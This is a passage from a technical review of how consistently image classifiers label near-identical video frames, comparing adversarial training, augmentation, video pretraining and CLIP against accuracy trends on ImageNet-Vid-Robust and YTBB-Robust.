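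AlexNet and NASNet-Large, which mark the ends of the range of ordinary networks, can define the line. AlexNet's odds of being right are 0.98 to 1 on the anchors (49.4%) and 0.47 to 1 under pm-10 (32.0%). NASNet-Large's are 3.46 to 1 (77.6%) and 1.64 to 1 (62.1%). For both networks, then, the odds fall to slightly under half. The line through these two points has $a = -0.730$ and $b = 0.985$, and for the adversarially trained ResNeXt it gives

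$$\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} = -0.730 + 0.985\,\ln\frac{0.543}{0.457} \approx -0.560, \qquad \beta \approx 36.3\%$$

The network's actual score of 40.8% is about 4.5 points higher. This comparison is only an illustration, since the published trend uses all the standard models. Still, the other ordinary networks in the 2019 list fall within about 3 points of the line, so the ResNeXt stands out a little. Shankar and colleagues put its advantage over networks of similar accuracy at 3 points and call it modest.

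The same method predicts 38.7% on YTBB-Robust, and the ResNeXt scores 43.2%, again 4.5 points higher. No ordinary network in that list is more than about 1.5 points above the line. One network would be weak evidence on either set alone, because its accuracies are uncertain by 2 to 3 points. But the two sets agree with each other and with the averages in the larger study, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

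The adversarially trained network is a poor practical choice. Two ordinary ResNeXt-101 models score 57.2% and 56.6% on their worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, about 16 points more than it does. Even VGG-11, a much simpler ordinary network, scores 41.3%.

The adversarially trained ResNeXt's correct answers aren't clearly steadier than those of ordinary networks. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, it fails on at least one similar frame for 25% of the anchor frames it gets right, compared with 22% for the ordinary ResNeXt-101s. On YTBB-Robust, the figure is 19%, compared with 24% for a modified ResNeXt-101, the closest ordinary network in the list. The adversarially trained network also gives many more wrong labels on ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

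### Training on noise, blur and compression

Shankar and colleagues also tested ResNet-50s that were each trained on one kind of corrupted image. If small defects in video frames cause the failures, training on similar defects should help. The table compares these models with the ordinary ResNet-50. Shot noise imitates the grain of a photo taken in low light, and impulse noise looks like scattered black and white dots.

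| Damage used in training | ImageNet-Vid-Robust: anchor | pm-10 | Drop | YTBB-Robust: anchor | pm-10 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 | 57.0% | 43.8% | 13.2 |
| JPEG compression | 68.8% | 53.2% | 15.6 | 62.3% | 45.7% | 16.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 67.4% | 50.6% | 16.8 | 60.2% | 45.7% | 14.5 |
| Shot noise | 66.5% | 51.1% | 15.4 | 61.3% | 46.4% | 14.9 |
| Impulse noise | 67.7% | 50.2% | 17.5 | 60.6% | 45.5% | 15.1 |
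| Gaussian blur | 67.7% | 52.5% | 15.2 | 57.5% | 41.8% | 15.7 |
| Defocus blur | 66.3% | 47.6% | 18.7 | 48.4% | 29.1% | 19.3 |

Every network in the table that trained on damaged pictures has a larger drop than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both sets. But the ordinary ResNet-50 has an unusually small drop, so this comparison is weak evidence that the training is even slightly harmful. The YTBB-Robust list also includes a ResNet-50 marked "regular", apparently trained in the same way but without the damage, and its drop is 15.1 points. Training on noise made almost no difference to the drop compared with that network. Training on noise or JPEG compression raised accuracy on the anchors of YTBB-Robust, which agrees with the results of Taori and colleagues for the same footage.

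A seventh network, trained on contrast changes, scores 38.3% on the anchors of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 23.3% under pm-10. Its 15.0-point drop matches the ordinary ResNet-50's, though it is a far worse classifier, so the drop alone is not enough to judge its robustness. The two-point line predicts 23.2% under pm-10 for a network with its anchor accuracy, which means the contrast training added essentially no robustness beyond the trend.

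### Synthetic tests as stand-ins for video

Human-checked frames are expensive, so a test on altered photographs that could predict stability on video would be useful. Gu and colleagues proposed two such tests. Across their 24 trained models, the correlation between conditional accuracy on neighbour frames and conditional accuracy on altered photographs was 0.97 for slight shifts, 0.96 for changes in colour saturation and 0.95 for changes in hue. It was much lower for Gaussian noise (0.65) and JPEG compression (0.40).

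Taori and colleagues reply that ordinary accuracy explains these correlations. A more accurate model tends to do better on shifted pictures, recoloured pictures and neighbour frames, so the three scores rise together even if none affects the others. This is especially likely with these 24 models, which are twelve designs trained twice, once from scratch and once with pretraining. The pretrained versions are all more accurate than the versions trained from scratch, and any scores that pretraining improves will correlate across the set.

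One model in the larger study was trained on pictures with altered saturation. When the saturation of the test pictures changed, it lost only 1% of accuracy, compared with 12% for a baseline model. On video frames, however, its accuracy dropped 18 points, almost as much as the baseline's 19. This suggests that resistance to saturation changes does little to make predictions on video stable.

The reply doesn't settle the question for translation, which had the highest correlation (0.97), because the synthetic changes in the larger study include noise, blur, weather effects and colour changes, but no simple shifts of the picture. Robustness to shifts could also plausibly help on video, since cameras and objects move. But the correlation for translation has the same problem with accuracy as the others, and Zhang's networks, which are steadier under shifts, didn't stand out on video frames.

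To remove the influence of accuracy, Taori and colleagues calculated effective robustness for each synthetic change and correlated it with effective robustness on the consistency shift. They left out the standard models, which define the trend. The table shows some of the results.

| Synthetic change | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks (average of four) | 0.84 | 0.70 |
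| JPEG compression | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Saturation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Brightness | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Fog | −0.59 | −0.56 |
| Contrast | −0.61 | −0.50 |

Colour changes, which looked promising in the smaller study, are weak predictors here, and resistance to adversarial attacks is the best predictor. Each attack altered a picture in 100 small steps to try to make the model misclassify it, while keeping the overall change far too small for a person to notice.

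These correlations probably come largely from one group of models. Adversarially trained networks do better than expected on attacks and video frames but worse on changes such as contrast. If these networks form a separate cluster, that cluster alone can produce a high positive correlation for attacks and a negative one for contrast. Taori and colleagues similarly found these measures largely uncorrelated, apart from the link between attacks and video among adversarially trained models.

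The JPEG result is a reason not to choose a training method based on such correlations. Resistance to JPEG compression correlates at 0.80 with effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, yet the ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images had a larger drop in accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both video sets.

### Why adversarial training might help

It is odd that adversarial training helps at all, because it prepares a network for much smaller changes than those in video. Gu and colleagues found that only 1.6% of their frame pairs, and almost none of the pairs on which a model failed, fell within the usual adversarial limit. Protection that stopped exactly at that limit would therefore prevent almost no failures on video. They reported that under 0.01% of the failing pairs fell within the limit, but if those pairs came from one model's results on the 10,000 pairs, there were at most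 a few hundred of them, too few to support such a precise figure.

The largest pixel change may exaggerate how different two frames are, since it can come from a single pixel on a moving edge. A network that has learned to respond gradually to small changes everywhere may also respond more gradually to such frames, even though the largest pixel change between them far exceeds the limit used in training.

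Another possibility is that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail, which is what small movements disturb most. Take a pattern of stripes that repeats every $P$ pixels, with brightness varying as a smooth wave. If the pattern moves sideways by one pixel, the largest possible change in a pixel's brightness, as a share of the full range from the darkest to the brightest part of the wave, is

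$$\sin\frac{\pi}{P}$$

When striped images shift by one pixel, a pixel's brightness can change by up to 71% of the full range if the stripes repeat every four pixels, but by only 10% if they repeat every 32. A network that relies mainly on broad shapes would therefore be less affected by the differences between neighbouring frames. The correlations fit this idea, since noise and JPEG compression mostly damage fine detail, whereas fog and contrast changes alter broad areas.

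But networks trained on noise or blur should also learn to rely less on fine detail, and they didn't beat the trend. Some resistance to attacks isn't enough either. In the larger study, a ResNet-50 trained on Gaussian noise averaged about 44% accuracy under the four attacks, roughly double the 21% of an ordinary ResNet-50 and slightly above the 41% of the adversarially trained ResNeXt. Yet the noise-trained ResNet-50 that Shankar and colleagues tested on video frames, which may not be the same network, was no steadier than the trend predicts. Adversarial training must have some effect that training on noise doesn't, but the attack scores alone don't show what it is.

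Part of the apparent benefit could also come from how the networks are compared. Most ordinary networks with low accuracy are small or old, while an adversarially trained network is a modern design made less accurate by its training. The adversarially trained network may correctly classify a different, easier set of anchors, from videos where the neighbouring frames are easier too. The standard group does include ResNet-50s that are weak because they were trained on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, which makes the comparison fairer. Comparing two networks only on anchors that both classify correctly would be a better check.

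### Later tests on the same frames

A milder form of adversarial training reduces accuracy less. In *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022) used ImageNet-Vid-Robust to test a network trained this way and another trained on a mix of ordinary and artistically restyled photographs, which discourages a network from relying on texture.

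| Training | Anchor | pm-10 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.7% | 52.4% | 15.3 |
| Mild adversarial training | 65.2% | 51.6% | 13.6 |
| Restyled and ordinary photographs | 68.4% | 51.7% | 16.7 |

The adversarially trained network again has the smallest drop. Its relative robustness is −0.8 points, or about nine anchors, which is too small to distinguish from zero. So the heavy losses in the earlier study aren't inevitable, but the milder training still didn't raise accuracy on the worst frames. Training on restyled photographs gave no advantage under pm-10 either, despite slightly better accuracy on the anchors.

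*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, 2020) separately compares 39 models on 23 measures of robustness. The comparison includes both video sets and their pm-10 scores. The measures ranked the models in very similar orders, which fits the finding that ordinary accuracy accounts for most of the differences.

The team then tested how much information each measure adds to ImageNet accuracy. They sorted the networks into 12 families by training method or design, and trained a simple statistical model to predict a network's family from its scores. Adding a score on video frames, or on another set of pictures not derived from ImageNet, improved the predictions most, though only slightly. Scores on video frames therefore seem to measure something that ImageNet accuracy misses. This doesn't identify a method that reduces flicker, because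 a family can be recognisable by doing either worse or better than expected.

Djolonga and colleagues also found that running small ResNets and EfficientNets on larger versions of the test pictures, or briefly fine-tuning them at a higher resolution, could substantially raise accuracy on both the anchors and the worst frames. It didn't help the larger networks. This is useful for anyone running a small network on video, but because both accuracies rose, it isn't evidence of beating the trend.

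Some later comparisons leave out the video sets. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) reuses the code and many of the models from the 204-model study. Its natural shifts are a newer copy of the ImageNet test set, sketches, artistic renditions, objects in unusual poses, and the pictures selected to fool ResNet-50. They call a model robust if it is at least 75% accurate on ImageNet and keeps at least 90% of that accuracy on average across the shifted pictures. A model could meet this standard and still change its prediction between neighbouring frames, because none of the test pictures come in near-identical groups.

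## Training on video frames and for stable predictions

Most of the methods compared so far change how a network learns from still photographs. A more direct approach is to train the network on video, or to penalise it when its output changes between similar pictures. Some of these methods shrink the drop in accuracy, but ordinary accuracy often changes a lot too, which makes the smaller drop hard to interpret.

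### Fine-tuning on video frames

Shankar and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks on labelled frames from the training sets of ImageNet-Vid and Youtube-BB. The networks learn what video footage looks like and which broad classes the test uses. Each frame is treated as a separate picture, so they don't learn to compare one frame with the next. The table shows accuracies before and after fine-tuning, mostly from the 2019 version of the paper.

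| Network | Test set | Anchor | pm-10 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 67.5% → 80.8% | 52.5% → 65.7% | 15.0 → 15.1 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 72.8% → 84.8% | 57.0% → 70.2% | 15.8 → 14.6 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 49.4% → 57.3% | 32.0% → 43.6% | 17.4 → 13.7 |
| ResNet-50 | YTBB-Robust | 57.0% → 91.4% | 43.8% → 82.0% | 13.2 → 9.4 |
| ResNet-152 | YTBB-Robust | 60.8% → 92.9% | 46.5% → 84.7% | 14.3 → 8.2 |
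| AlexNet | YTBB-Robust | 45.3% → 80.6% | 30.5% → 64.4% | 14.8 → 16.2 |

ResNet-50's accuracy on anchor frames rose by 13 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 34 points on YTBB-Robust. Its accuracy drop stayed the same on the first dataset and shrank by 3.8 points on the second.

On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, higher accuracy explains the whole improvement. The rough trend line through AlexNet and NASNet-Large predicts 66.5% on the worst frames for a network with 80.8% anchor accuracy, and the fine-tuned ResNet-50 scores 65.7%. The fine-tuned AlexNet scores 4.4 points above the line. But VGG-11, an ordinary network, has the same anchor accuracy (57.3%) and scores only 2.3 points lower on the worst frames. That difference is within the uncertainty of the scores.

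YTBB-Robust is harder to judge because no ordinary network in the 2019 list gets above 65.2% on its anchors. Any prediction for a network at 91.4% has to extend the trend far beyond the data. With log-odds, the line through AlexNet and NASNet-Large gives

$$\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} = -0.617 + 1.095\,\ln\frac{0.914}{0.086} \approx 1.97, \qquad \beta \approx 87.8\%$$

This predicts a drop of only 3.6 points, so the fine-tuned ResNet-50, with a drop of 9.4, does worse than expected. A straight line through the plain percentages predicts 79.7% on the worst frames, a drop of 11.7 points. If that line is right, higher accuracy explains about 1.5 of the 3.8 points by which the drop fell, and fine-tuning adds some robustness beyond that. Log-odds fit ordinary models better, but nobody has checked whether they still do at accuracies this high. The fine-tuned AlexNet scores below both lines. These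 results are therefore weak evidence that training on frames adds any robustness beyond what comes with higher accuracy.

For ImageNet-Vid, the team used every training frame, about 1.18 million from 4,000 videos, or roughly 295 per video. The network therefore saw long runs of near-identical pictures, usually with the same label, which makes it more surprising that its drop didn't change. For Youtube-BB, the team used only the anchors that Gu and colleagues had drawn from separate shots, and the drop shrank. The two collections differ in other ways too, but showing a network many near-duplicates doesn't seem to be enough to shrink the drop. The network may learn to label those videos consistently without becoming steadier on new ones.

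Shankar and colleagues also tried richer labels by training an object detector, Faster R-CNN, on ImageNet-Vid frames with boxes drawn around the objects. They took the class of its most confident box as its prediction for the whole frame. The detector scored 77.6% on the anchors and 65.4% on the worst frames, a drop of about 12 points, compared with 15.1 for the fine-tuned classifier. The two are almost equally accurate on the worst frames, and the detector's drop is smaller only because it is less accurate on the anchors.

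NASNet-Large, an ordinary network, matches the detector's 77.6% accuracy on the anchors but scores only 62.1% on the worst frames, 3.3 points less than the detector. The difference might come from learning where the object is, or it might be chance, since each accuracy is uncertain by about 3 points and Shankar and colleagues put the detector's smaller drop within the error bars. *Representation learning from videos in-the-wild* (2020) also suggests that learning about objects separately from their surroundings improves robustness, but its evidence is higher accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, which doesn't show whether predictions are steady between frames.

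### Training on the worst neighbour

Fine-tuning lowers the average error over all frames, whereas pm-10 accuracy depends on the worst one. Shankar and colleagues therefore tried using the worst frame as the training target. For a training frame $x_t$ with label $y_t$, let $\mathcal{N}_k(x_t)$ be the frames within $k$ frames of it that have the same label, and let $L$ be the usual training error. The new loss is

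$$\hat{L}(f(x_t), y_t) = \max_{\hat{x} \in \mathcal{N}_k(x_t)} L(f(\hat{x}), y_t)$$

This is adversarial training that uses real video frames instead of altered pixels. The table compares the resulting network with three other ResNet-50s on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The last column gives the share of correctly classified anchors that have at least one misclassified neighbour.

| Training | Anchor | pm-10 | Drop | Correct anchors lost |
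|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 | 22% |
| Fine-tuned on frames | 80.8% | 65.7% | 15.1 | 19% |
| Fine-tuned on worst neighbours | 36.2% | 29.8% | 6.4 | 18% |
| ImageNet with contrast changes | 38.3% | 23.3% | 15.0 | 39% |

The drop in accuracy from anchor frames to worst frames shrank from 15.1 to 6.4 points, the smallest of any ResNet-50 in the paper, but accuracy fell sharply on both. Shankar and colleagues report losses of 31.3 points on the anchors and 22.7 on the worst frames, measured against the ImageNet-only network. The 15.1-point drop is from the fine-tuned network, however, and against that baseline the losses are 44.6 and 35.9 points.

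The drop is smaller mostly because the worst-neighbour network gets fewer anchors right to begin with. When it does get an anchor right, it fails on a similar frame 18% of the time, almost the same rate as the ordinary fine-tuned network. It therefore gives far more wrong labels, while its correct ones are hardly more stable.

The worst-neighbour network still beats other inaccurate networks on the worst frames. The network trained on contrast changes is slightly more accurate on the anchors but 6.5 points less accurate on the worst frames. For a network with 36.2% anchor accuracy, the rough trend line predicts 21.6% accuracy on the worst frames. The worst-neighbour network is about 8 points above that, although this again extends the line beyond the ordinary networks. In Taori and colleagues' terms, it has high effective robustness but very poor relative robustness.

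Part of that advantage could come from the network giving a few common answers to most pictures, which would make its predictions trivially stable. The two accuracies alone can't rule this out.

The collapse may be due to bad training frames, since nobody reviewed them by eye and a blurred or half-hidden animal keeps its label. If 1% of frames were useless and they were scattered at random, 18% of groups of 20 would contain at least one, and the loss would nearly always select it. Bad frames tend to come in runs, so the real share would be lower, but training would still concentrate on the least informative frames. Shankar and colleagues call the loss a promising direction. A milder version that mixes average and worst-frame error seems worth testing, since milder adversarial training also reduced accuracy less.

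### Six regularisers on twelve networks

Gu and colleagues looked for training changes that improve stability without such a loss of accuracy. They tested six regularisers, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely or too confidently. Several act on the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts to percentages.

| Technique | What it does | Gain named in the paper |
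|---|---|---|
| Adversarial logit pairing | Penalises different logits for a picture and its adversarially altered copy | 0.8 points (MobileNet-V1) |
| Clean logit pairing | Penalises different logits for two unrelated pictures | 1.0 (VGG-19) |
| Clean logit squeezing | Penalises large logits | 1.3 (VGG-19) |
| Weight decay | Penalises large weights | 1.2 (ResNet-152) |
| Label smoothing | Sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100% | none |
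| Sigmoid outputs | Scores each class separately, so the scores need not add up to 100% | none |

The team tried 25 settings for each technique. The gains are in conditional accuracy on neighbour frames, and no technique improved all twelve designs.

These gains are small but not negligible. The best classifiers in the study lose only about 3% on this score, so one point could be a good part of the loss. The bigger concern is that the largest gains will partly reflect luck, because testing six techniques on twelve designs makes 72 comparisons, each with 25 settings to choose from. An effect would be more convincing if it appeared in closely related networks, such as both VGG-16 and VGG-19.

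Every network stayed within 1.2% of its original accuracy, so accuracy was roughly controlled, but a slight rise could still account for some of a one-point gain.

### Stability training

In stability training, the method of Zheng and colleagues, the program makes a copy $x'$ of each picture $x$ with random noise added to every pixel, and adds a penalty for giving the two versions different scores:

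$$L(x, x') = L_0(x) + \alpha\, L_{\text{stability}}(x, x')$$

$$L_{\text{stability}}(x, x') = -\sum_j P(y_j \mid x)\,\log P(y_j \mid x')$$

Here $L_0$ is the usual classification error, $P(y_j \mid x)$ is the score for class $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Stability training only trains the network to give the same answer on the noisy copy as on the original, whereas ordinary noise augmentation also trains it to classify the noisy copy correctly. Zheng and colleagues chose stability training because noise augmentation had badly hurt a related network that ranks pictures by similarity, lowering its score from 7,312 to 5,065 at the stronger noise level.

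The penalty does slightly more than its name suggests. Writing $p_j$ and $q_j$ for the scores on the clean and noisy pictures, it splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_j p_j \log q_j = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j + \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The first part of the penalty measures how uncertain the network is about the clean picture. The second measures the difference between the predictions and is zero when they match. If the network scores two classes at 50% each on both versions of the picture, the predictions are identical, yet the penalty is still $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the network more confident or by making its predictions more stable. Moving predictions away from near-ties might reduce flicker, but it could also make the network more confident in wrong answers.

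Zheng and colleagues tested the method on Inception, a convolutional network, using ImageNet photographs with JPEG compression. At the heaviest compression, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.9%. Accuracy on the original photographs barely changed (77.8% against 77.9%), so higher ordinary accuracy can't explain the gain. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, found that the method matched or beat augmentation for specific distortions, and made networks more robust to kinds and strengths of distortion that were absent from training.

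The paper by Zheng and colleagues illustrates the problem with two frames of a fox, but its classification experiments use compressed photographs, not video. Success on compressed photographs is a poor guide to flicker, because networks trained on noise or JPEG compression were no steadier on human-checked frames than the trend predicts. An obvious variant would replace the noisy copy with a neighbouring video frame. That frame wouldn't need a label, as long as both frames were known to show the same thing.

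### Learning from unlabelled video

Self-supervised learning from video uses much the same idea. Researchers first train the network without labels to give similar representations to frames from the same clip, then train it to classify.

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) describe a method called VIVI in *Self-Supervised Learning of Video-Induced Visual Invariances*. They trained a ResNet-50 on 3.7 million YouTube videos. One part of the loss pulls together the representations of frames from the same shot and pushes apart those from different shots. Another part trains the network to predict the representation of a later shot from earlier ones. For the flicker test, they trained on the videos and labelled ImageNet photographs together. They sampled the videos at one frame per second, so even consecutive training frames were further apart in time than an anchor and its neighbours usually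 are.

On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, this network scored 62.2% on the anchors and 46.3% under pm-10, a drop of 15.9 points. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 68.0% and 49.9%, a drop of 18.1 points. Tschannen and colleagues call their network slightly more robust but say that the results are within error bars. Even that overstates its advantage, because they didn't account for its lower anchor accuracy. Relative to anchor accuracy, the drop is 26% for their network and 27% for the ordinary one, and their network's pm-10 accuracy is 3.6 points lower.

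VITO, the later method of Parthasarathy and colleagues, gave better results. It takes two frames from a clip of 2.56 seconds, then crops and recolours each at random. A small added network learns which regions of each frame to weight most heavily. If $z$ and $z'$ are the resulting representations and $z_n$ are those of frames from other videos, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(z \cdot z')}{\exp(z \cdot z') + \sum_n \exp(z \cdot z_n)}$$

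The loss is small when the two frames have similar representations and frames from other videos have different ones. Without the second requirement, the network could make the loss small by giving every picture the same representation.

The team searched for video clips whose titles named an ImageNet class, then kept those in which an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 recognised that class. About 1.18 million of 5 million clips passed. ImageNet labels therefore influenced the pretraining, even though the loss does not use them.

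The table compares VITO with other ResNet-50s on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. MoCLR and DINO are self-supervised methods trained on ImageNet photographs, and CycleCon is another video method. The last column gives the worst-frame accuracy that the rough trend line predicts.

| Pretraining | Source | Anchor | pm-10 | Drop | Predicted pm-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with labels | photographs | 67.7% | 52.4% | 15.3 | 50.0% |
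| MoCLR | photographs | 64.7% | 50.0% | 14.7 | 46.7% |
| DINO | photographs | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | 47.2% |
| VIVI | video | 57.9% | 36.5% | 21.4 | 39.7% |
| CycleCon | video | 50.4% | 30.1% | 20.3 | 32.9% |
| VITO | video | 70.6% | 57.2% | 13.4 | 53.3% |

VITO is the best classifier in the table on both anchors and worst frames. It beats the ordinary ResNet-50 on worst frames by 4.8 points, or about 53 anchors. It also scores higher on worst frames than any ordinary network of similar anchor accuracy in the 2019 list. The closest of these, DenseNet-161, scores 71.4% on anchors and 55.1% on worst frames.

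Parthasarathy and colleagues didn't compare networks of equal accuracy, and adjusting for accuracy shrinks VITO's advantage. Based on the trend line, VITO's higher anchor accuracy accounts for 3.3 of the 4.8 points. The remaining 1.5 points, or about 17 anchors, are too few to establish an effect.

DINO is an even bigger problem for the idea that learning from video is what helps. It learned from still photographs, yet its drop is slightly smaller than VITO's and it is further above the line. The other two video methods are below the line. This version of VIVI, which apparently learned from video without the ImageNet labels, did much worse than the one Tschannen and colleagues tested. Perhaps matching different views of the same picture helps, wherever the views come from, or perhaps VITO's selection of clips matters more than its use of motion.

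VITO's lead is larger on the worst frames because pm-10 selects each network's failures. The paper instead attributes the larger lead to the anchor being the cleanest frame and recognition getting harder as time passes, but Shankar and colleagues drew the anchors at random.

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) describes networks that keep learning while they process test images, by predicting how far an image has been rotated. For ImageNet-Vid-Robust, it reports accuracy only on the anchor frames, so it does not measure flicker.

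### Smoother scores and steadier labels

Recent methods often penalise changes in a network's scores over time. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Time in Static Classifiers*, turn a single photograph into a short artificial film by gradually rotating, zooming or recolouring it. They then train a classifier on these sequences with three terms. One rewards correct labels, another rewards sequences of scores that resemble the typical sequence for the class, and the third penalises the squared change in scores between consecutive frames:

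$$\frac{1}{\tau-1}\sum_{t=2}^{\tau} \lVert \phi_t - \phi_{t-1} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\phi_t$ is the list of class scores for frame $t$ and $\tau$ is the number of frames. The full method raised accuracy on photographs of dog breeds from 93.5% to 96.3% and improved detection of unusual events in surveillance video. Neither result measures how often the label changes between near-identical frames.

Smoother scores don't guarantee steadier labels. With two classes, a move from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51% changes the label but adds only 0.0008 to the sum. A move from 95% and 5% to 60% and 40% keeps the label the same but adds 0.245, about 300 times as much. The penalty therefore mainly affects large score changes, which include the most worrying failures, and has little effect on near-ties.

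A strong penalty can also make a model miss real changes. *Instant Video Models* derives when this happens for a loss that adds the error on each frame to $\lambda$ times the change between consecutive predictions. Suppose a bird appears in only the middle one of three frames, so the correct outputs are 0, 1, 0. Those outputs have a loss of $2\lambda$ because the prediction changes twice. Predicting 0 throughout has a loss of 1 for missing the bird, which is lower once $\lambda$ exceeds ½. Below ½, the correct sequence always has the lowest loss. For a sequence of $\tau$ frames, if $\lambda$ is above $\tau - 1$, repeating the first prediction on every later frame gives the lowest loss, whatever happens in the scene.

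The paper's own remedy leaves the original network unchanged and adds small modules that blend its internal values for the current frame with those from earlier frames. In image enhancement, this cut frame-to-frame variation by up to about 35% while improving picture quality. The other tests cover noise removal, depth estimation and segmentation (labeling every pixel), but none covers whole-image classification. Because the modules use past frames, the modified network is no longer a single-image model.

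*Time2General* (2026), a video segmentation method, penalises changes in prediction between frames only at pixels whose correct label stays the same, to avoid penalising real changes. It compares frames at several distances in time, so the model can't avoid the penalty by changing its output slowly over many frames. The same rule would suit a classifier trained on ImageNet-Vid, which already has the labels it requires for every training frame.

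*Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) tests segmentation models on drone video by measuring the share of pixels whose label changes between consecutive sampled frames. For a model called SegEarth-OV, the average over five scenes was 30.3%. Some of this came from the drone's movement, which puts a different part of the ground at the same pixel. After the researchers used depth and camera position to match points on the ground, 26.2% of the labels still changed. They didn't check by eye that the frames looked alike or train the models to reduce these changes, but the correction for camera motion would make this a useful test for training methods that aim to reduce them.

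## Web-scale pretraining and current models

The training methods described so far mostly use ImageNet's million or so photographs, or a few million video clips. Two models that learned from hundreds of millions of extra images lose much less accuracy on the human-checked frames, with the smallest drops of any accurate classifiers in the core studies. They also get more anchors right than most ordinary networks, so, as with every other method, their small drops have to be checked against their accuracy.

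CLIP is the better known of the two. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. Its image network and text network each turn their input into a list of numbers. Training makes the two lists more similar for an image and its own text, and less similar for mismatched pairs.

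To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". Write $u(x)$ for the list that represents picture $x$, and $v(t_c)$ for the list that represents the sentence about class $c$. The prediction is the class whose sentence is most similar to the picture:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c \; \cos\big(u(x),\, v(t_c)\big)$$

This is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs only the names of the classes and no labelled examples of them.

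The other model is EfficientNet-L2, a very large convolutional network trained with NoisyStudent. In this method, a trained network labels 300 million extra images from an internal Google collection, and a new network learns from those labels with added noise, such as random changes to the images.

### Scores on the human-checked frames

The table gives accuracies from Radford and colleagues' paper, including those of two models for comparison. One is CLIP with its matching of images to sentences replaced by a final layer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. The other, FixResNeXt, is a large convolutional network that learned from about a billion Instagram images.

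| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust: anchor | pm-10 | Drop | YTBB-Robust: anchor | pm-10 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 95.3% | 89.2% | 6.1 | 95.2% | 88.5% | 6.7 |
| CLIP with ImageNet layer | 89.1% | 77.2% | 11.9 | 68.7% | 63.1% | 5.6 |
| NoisyStudent | 88.0% | 82.1% | 5.9 | 67.7% | 63.5% | 4.2 |
| FixResNeXt | 85.8% | 72.2% | 13.6 | 68.9% | 57.7% | 11.2 |

Zero-shot CLIP has the highest accuracy on the worst frames of both sets, by a wide margin on YTBB-Robust. NoisyStudent has the smallest drops in accuracy, though on ImageNet-Vid-Robust its drop is only 0.2 points smaller than CLIP's, or about two anchors. On YTBB-Robust, NoisyStudent classifies far fewer anchors correctly than CLIP, so its accuracy has less room to fall. Both models fail on at least one similar frame for 6% to 7% of the anchors they classify correctly, compared with 22% or 23% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

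CLIP is a large practical improvement over a ResNet-50, and a better choice for anyone who needs steady labels on ordinary footage and can run it. Shankar and colleagues call it significantly more robust than anything else they tested, and treat it as an exception to their otherwise discouraging results. They didn't investigate why, partly because most researchers can't afford to train such a model.

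### Whether accuracy explains CLIP's small drop

The rough trend line through AlexNet and NASNet-Large, fitted to log-odds as before, gives a prediction for an ordinary network with CLIP's 95.3% anchor accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust:

$$\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} = -0.730 + 0.985\,\ln\frac{0.953}{0.047} \approx 2.23, \qquad \beta \approx 90.3\%$$

CLIP scores 89.2%, slightly below the line. On this reading, it is no more consistent than its accuracy predicts, and its drop is small because it makes few mistakes overall.

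The same line can be applied to the other three models.

| Model | Anchor | pm-10 | Predicted pm-10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 95.3% | 89.2% | 90.3% | −1.1 |
| CLIP with ImageNet layer | 89.1% | 77.2% | 79.2% | −2.0 |
| NoisyStudent | 88.0% | 82.1% | 77.4% | +4.7 |
| FixResNeXt | 85.8% | 72.2% | 73.9% | −1.7 |

The two versions of CLIP use the same image network, but one drops by 11.9 points and the other by 6.1. The line accounts for nearly all of that difference. Of the four models, only NoisyStudent clearly does better than the line predicts.

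The line's prediction for CLIP is doubtful because the line is drawn through only two networks. The better one gets 77.6% of the anchors right, so reaching CLIP's 95.3% takes a long extrapolation. Even if the line were exactly right, Shankar and colleagues' 95% interval for CLIP's anchor accuracy (93.8% to 96.4%) would allow predictions from 87.5% to 92.5%. CLIP also learned from different data, and no network trained only on ImageNet photographs comes close to 95% on these anchors, so an "ordinary network with CLIP's accuracy" is hypothetical.

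The rough line can be checked against one point on the published trend. Taori and colleagues give NoisyStudent, which scores 82.1%, an effective robustness of 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. Their trend is therefore at about 79.7% for a model with 88.0% anchor accuracy, 2.3 points above the rough line. A new line from AlexNet through this point predicts 92.0% for CLIP, 2.8 points more than CLIP scores. If anything, then, the published fit would give CLIP a lower effective robustness than the rough line does.

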